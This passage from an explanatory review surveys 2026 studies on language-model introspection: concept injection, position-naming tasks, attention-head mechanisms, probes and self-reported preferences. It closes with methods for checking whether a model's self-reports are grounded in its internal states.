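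Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may be detecting that something is unusual rather than that someone altered their activations. They don't claim to have shown that the models can't introspect. They concede that a model could pass their three-way test with a simple detector for each kind of manipulation, so passing would not prove second-order computation. They didn't test the Claude models that Lindsey studied.

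In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that noticing an unusual internal change is itself a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on the change and doesn't merely translate it into words. They also designed a harder task, in which they injected a concept at one of ten marked positions, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token, so the model could not rely on text it had already written.

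| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would score 10%. A general tendency to say yes can't explain the result, because "yes" doesn't identify a position. The models seldom chose a position when the researchers wrote the concept's name there instead of injecting its vector, so an odd word in the text didn't have the same effect as an injection. This answers part of the gaslight objection.

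However, Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the percentages don't describe concepts in general. The trials also didn't require the models to distinguish changes in the text from changes in the activations. A circuit that finds the most disturbed position could pass, and philosophers would disagree about whether to call that introspection.

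### When the content is present but the report fails

Zou and colleagues also identified two groups of attention heads that contribute to the report. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position, and "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model names any position. When the researchers took runs with an injection and replaced the output of 32 gate heads with their output from a run without one, the models answered "none" more often. Supplying the router heads' output from an injected run did not fully restore the reports. A model can therefore have information about the position available and still answer "none".

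Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found a similar gap in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The models had to report whether someone had altered their computation. Their reports scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of altered from unaltered runs. In the two models with calibrated interventions, a linear probe on the activations detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

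The probe's success is unsurprising, because adding a vector leaves a trace that a classifier can learn to find, and it doesn't show that the model represents the trace as a change. The result for Qwen2.5 7B is more revealing, because the model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident in it after an intervention. Its confidence scored 0.647, so some information reached the output without changing the answer. Ferrara also trained one model to report such changes, and it did so almost perfectly on new directions. He concludes that current open models can't introspect on such changes, but this doesn't extend to every task, since Zou and colleagues' small models located injections far better than chance.

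*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the form of the question matters in models that process images. The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B a gray image, asked what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was, and injected a concept while it answered. In 34.7% of trials, the model detected and named the concept without also claiming to see it. It gave only three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.

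When the prompt asked about the injection before asking about the image, the success rate fell to zero. To find out whether the concept was still available, the researchers used half of the concepts to estimate a direction that separated states in which the model leaned toward reporting an injection from states in which it didn't. They then added this direction at layer 45 in trials with the other half. The model claimed an injection in 80% of these trials and succeeded in 38.7%. The direction contained no information about which concept they had injected, so the model must have had that information already.

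The same direction did not help with a prompt adapted from Lindsey's. It raised the share of "yes" answers to 39%, but only 2.7% of trials succeeded. In about half of the trials, the model claimed to see the concept in the gray image, so the concept did reach the answer, but the model attributed it to the wrong source. With the original prompt, the direction mainly caused false alarms, such as reports of "apple" and "happiness" when the researchers had injected nothing. Making a model more willing to report its thoughts can therefore restore true reports or produce false ones, depending on the prompt.

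An ordinary picture of an unrelated object could also suppress the reports, lowering the success rate from 34.7% to 2.7%. When the researchers injected concepts at the positions of the image tokens, in up to 62% of trials the model described them as things it had seen, and it never named them as injected thoughts.

These experiments all rely on artificial changes to a model's vectors. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) instead studied preferences that a model had learned in training. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine by its noise and price. Each character had random weights for five attributes, and the training examples showed only the choices. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much each attribute mattered.

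Partway through training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the preference weights it reported correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. After more training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The choices provide better evidence than a probe alone could, because they show that the model was using the preferences all along. Over the same period, the preferences moved five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that produce reports could access the preferences only after this shift.

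### From a wrong emoji to self-reports in general

Mistakes like getting the seahorse emoji wrong or failing to count ten apples show that a model can be confident and wrong about its own abilities, and that it can represent something correctly but write something else. They don't show that everything a model says about itself is untrustworthy, but a fluent explanation shouldn't count as evidence of its own accuracy.

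The seahorse error is mainly about Unicode, and miscounts are about words and lists, so neither shows how often a model describes its own states correctly.

Self-reports vary in reliability. Gemma's success rate fell from 35% to zero when the researchers changed the order of the questions. One correct report also doesn't make a model's other reports reliable, since a model that correctly names an injected concept may still invent how the thought felt or how the model noticed it.

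A "yes" and a "no" from the same model can also deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose a model reports 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm. If half of the trials contain an injection, 44% of its "no" answers are wrong, so a "no" is weak evidence that nothing was injected. A "yes" is stronger evidence, but even if the model gives no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a "yes" would be right 87% of the time if half of the trials contained an injection, but only about 6% of the time if one in a hundred did.

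### Checking a particular report

Researchers can check a model's claim that it can do a task by having it attempt the task several times and comparing the results with an outside standard, such as the Unicode list for an emoji. The test should include impossible tasks, because a model that always says "I can" will be right about every task that can be done.

Suppose a model reports that it has the number three in mind. Researchers could replace its internal representation of three with that of five, leave the text unchanged, and ask again. A report grounded in that representation should change to five, and random changes of the same size should not have this effect. The report should also stay the same when the question is reworded, and another model given the same conversation should not be able to predict the number. Trials that leave the representation unchanged would show how often the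 model makes such claims anyway.

Even a report that passes may describe something the model isn't using. For example, Claude reported a line length, but researchers could change that length without moving Claude's line breaks. To show that the reported content drives a behavior, researchers have to change that content and check that both the report and the behavior change with it.

Researchers can test a model's report of how it reached an answer. If Claude carried a 1 when it added 36 and 59, some part of its computation should represent that 1, and removing that part should change the tens digit. Atkinson and colleagues developed a more general check, which measures how much each part of a model's added weights contributes to its choices and to its reports about them. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models whose reports were accurate and 0.08 in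 32 matched models whose reports were not. The check doesn't require anyone to understand the report, but so far it has worked only on models trained for this task, where the researchers already knew which reports were accurate.
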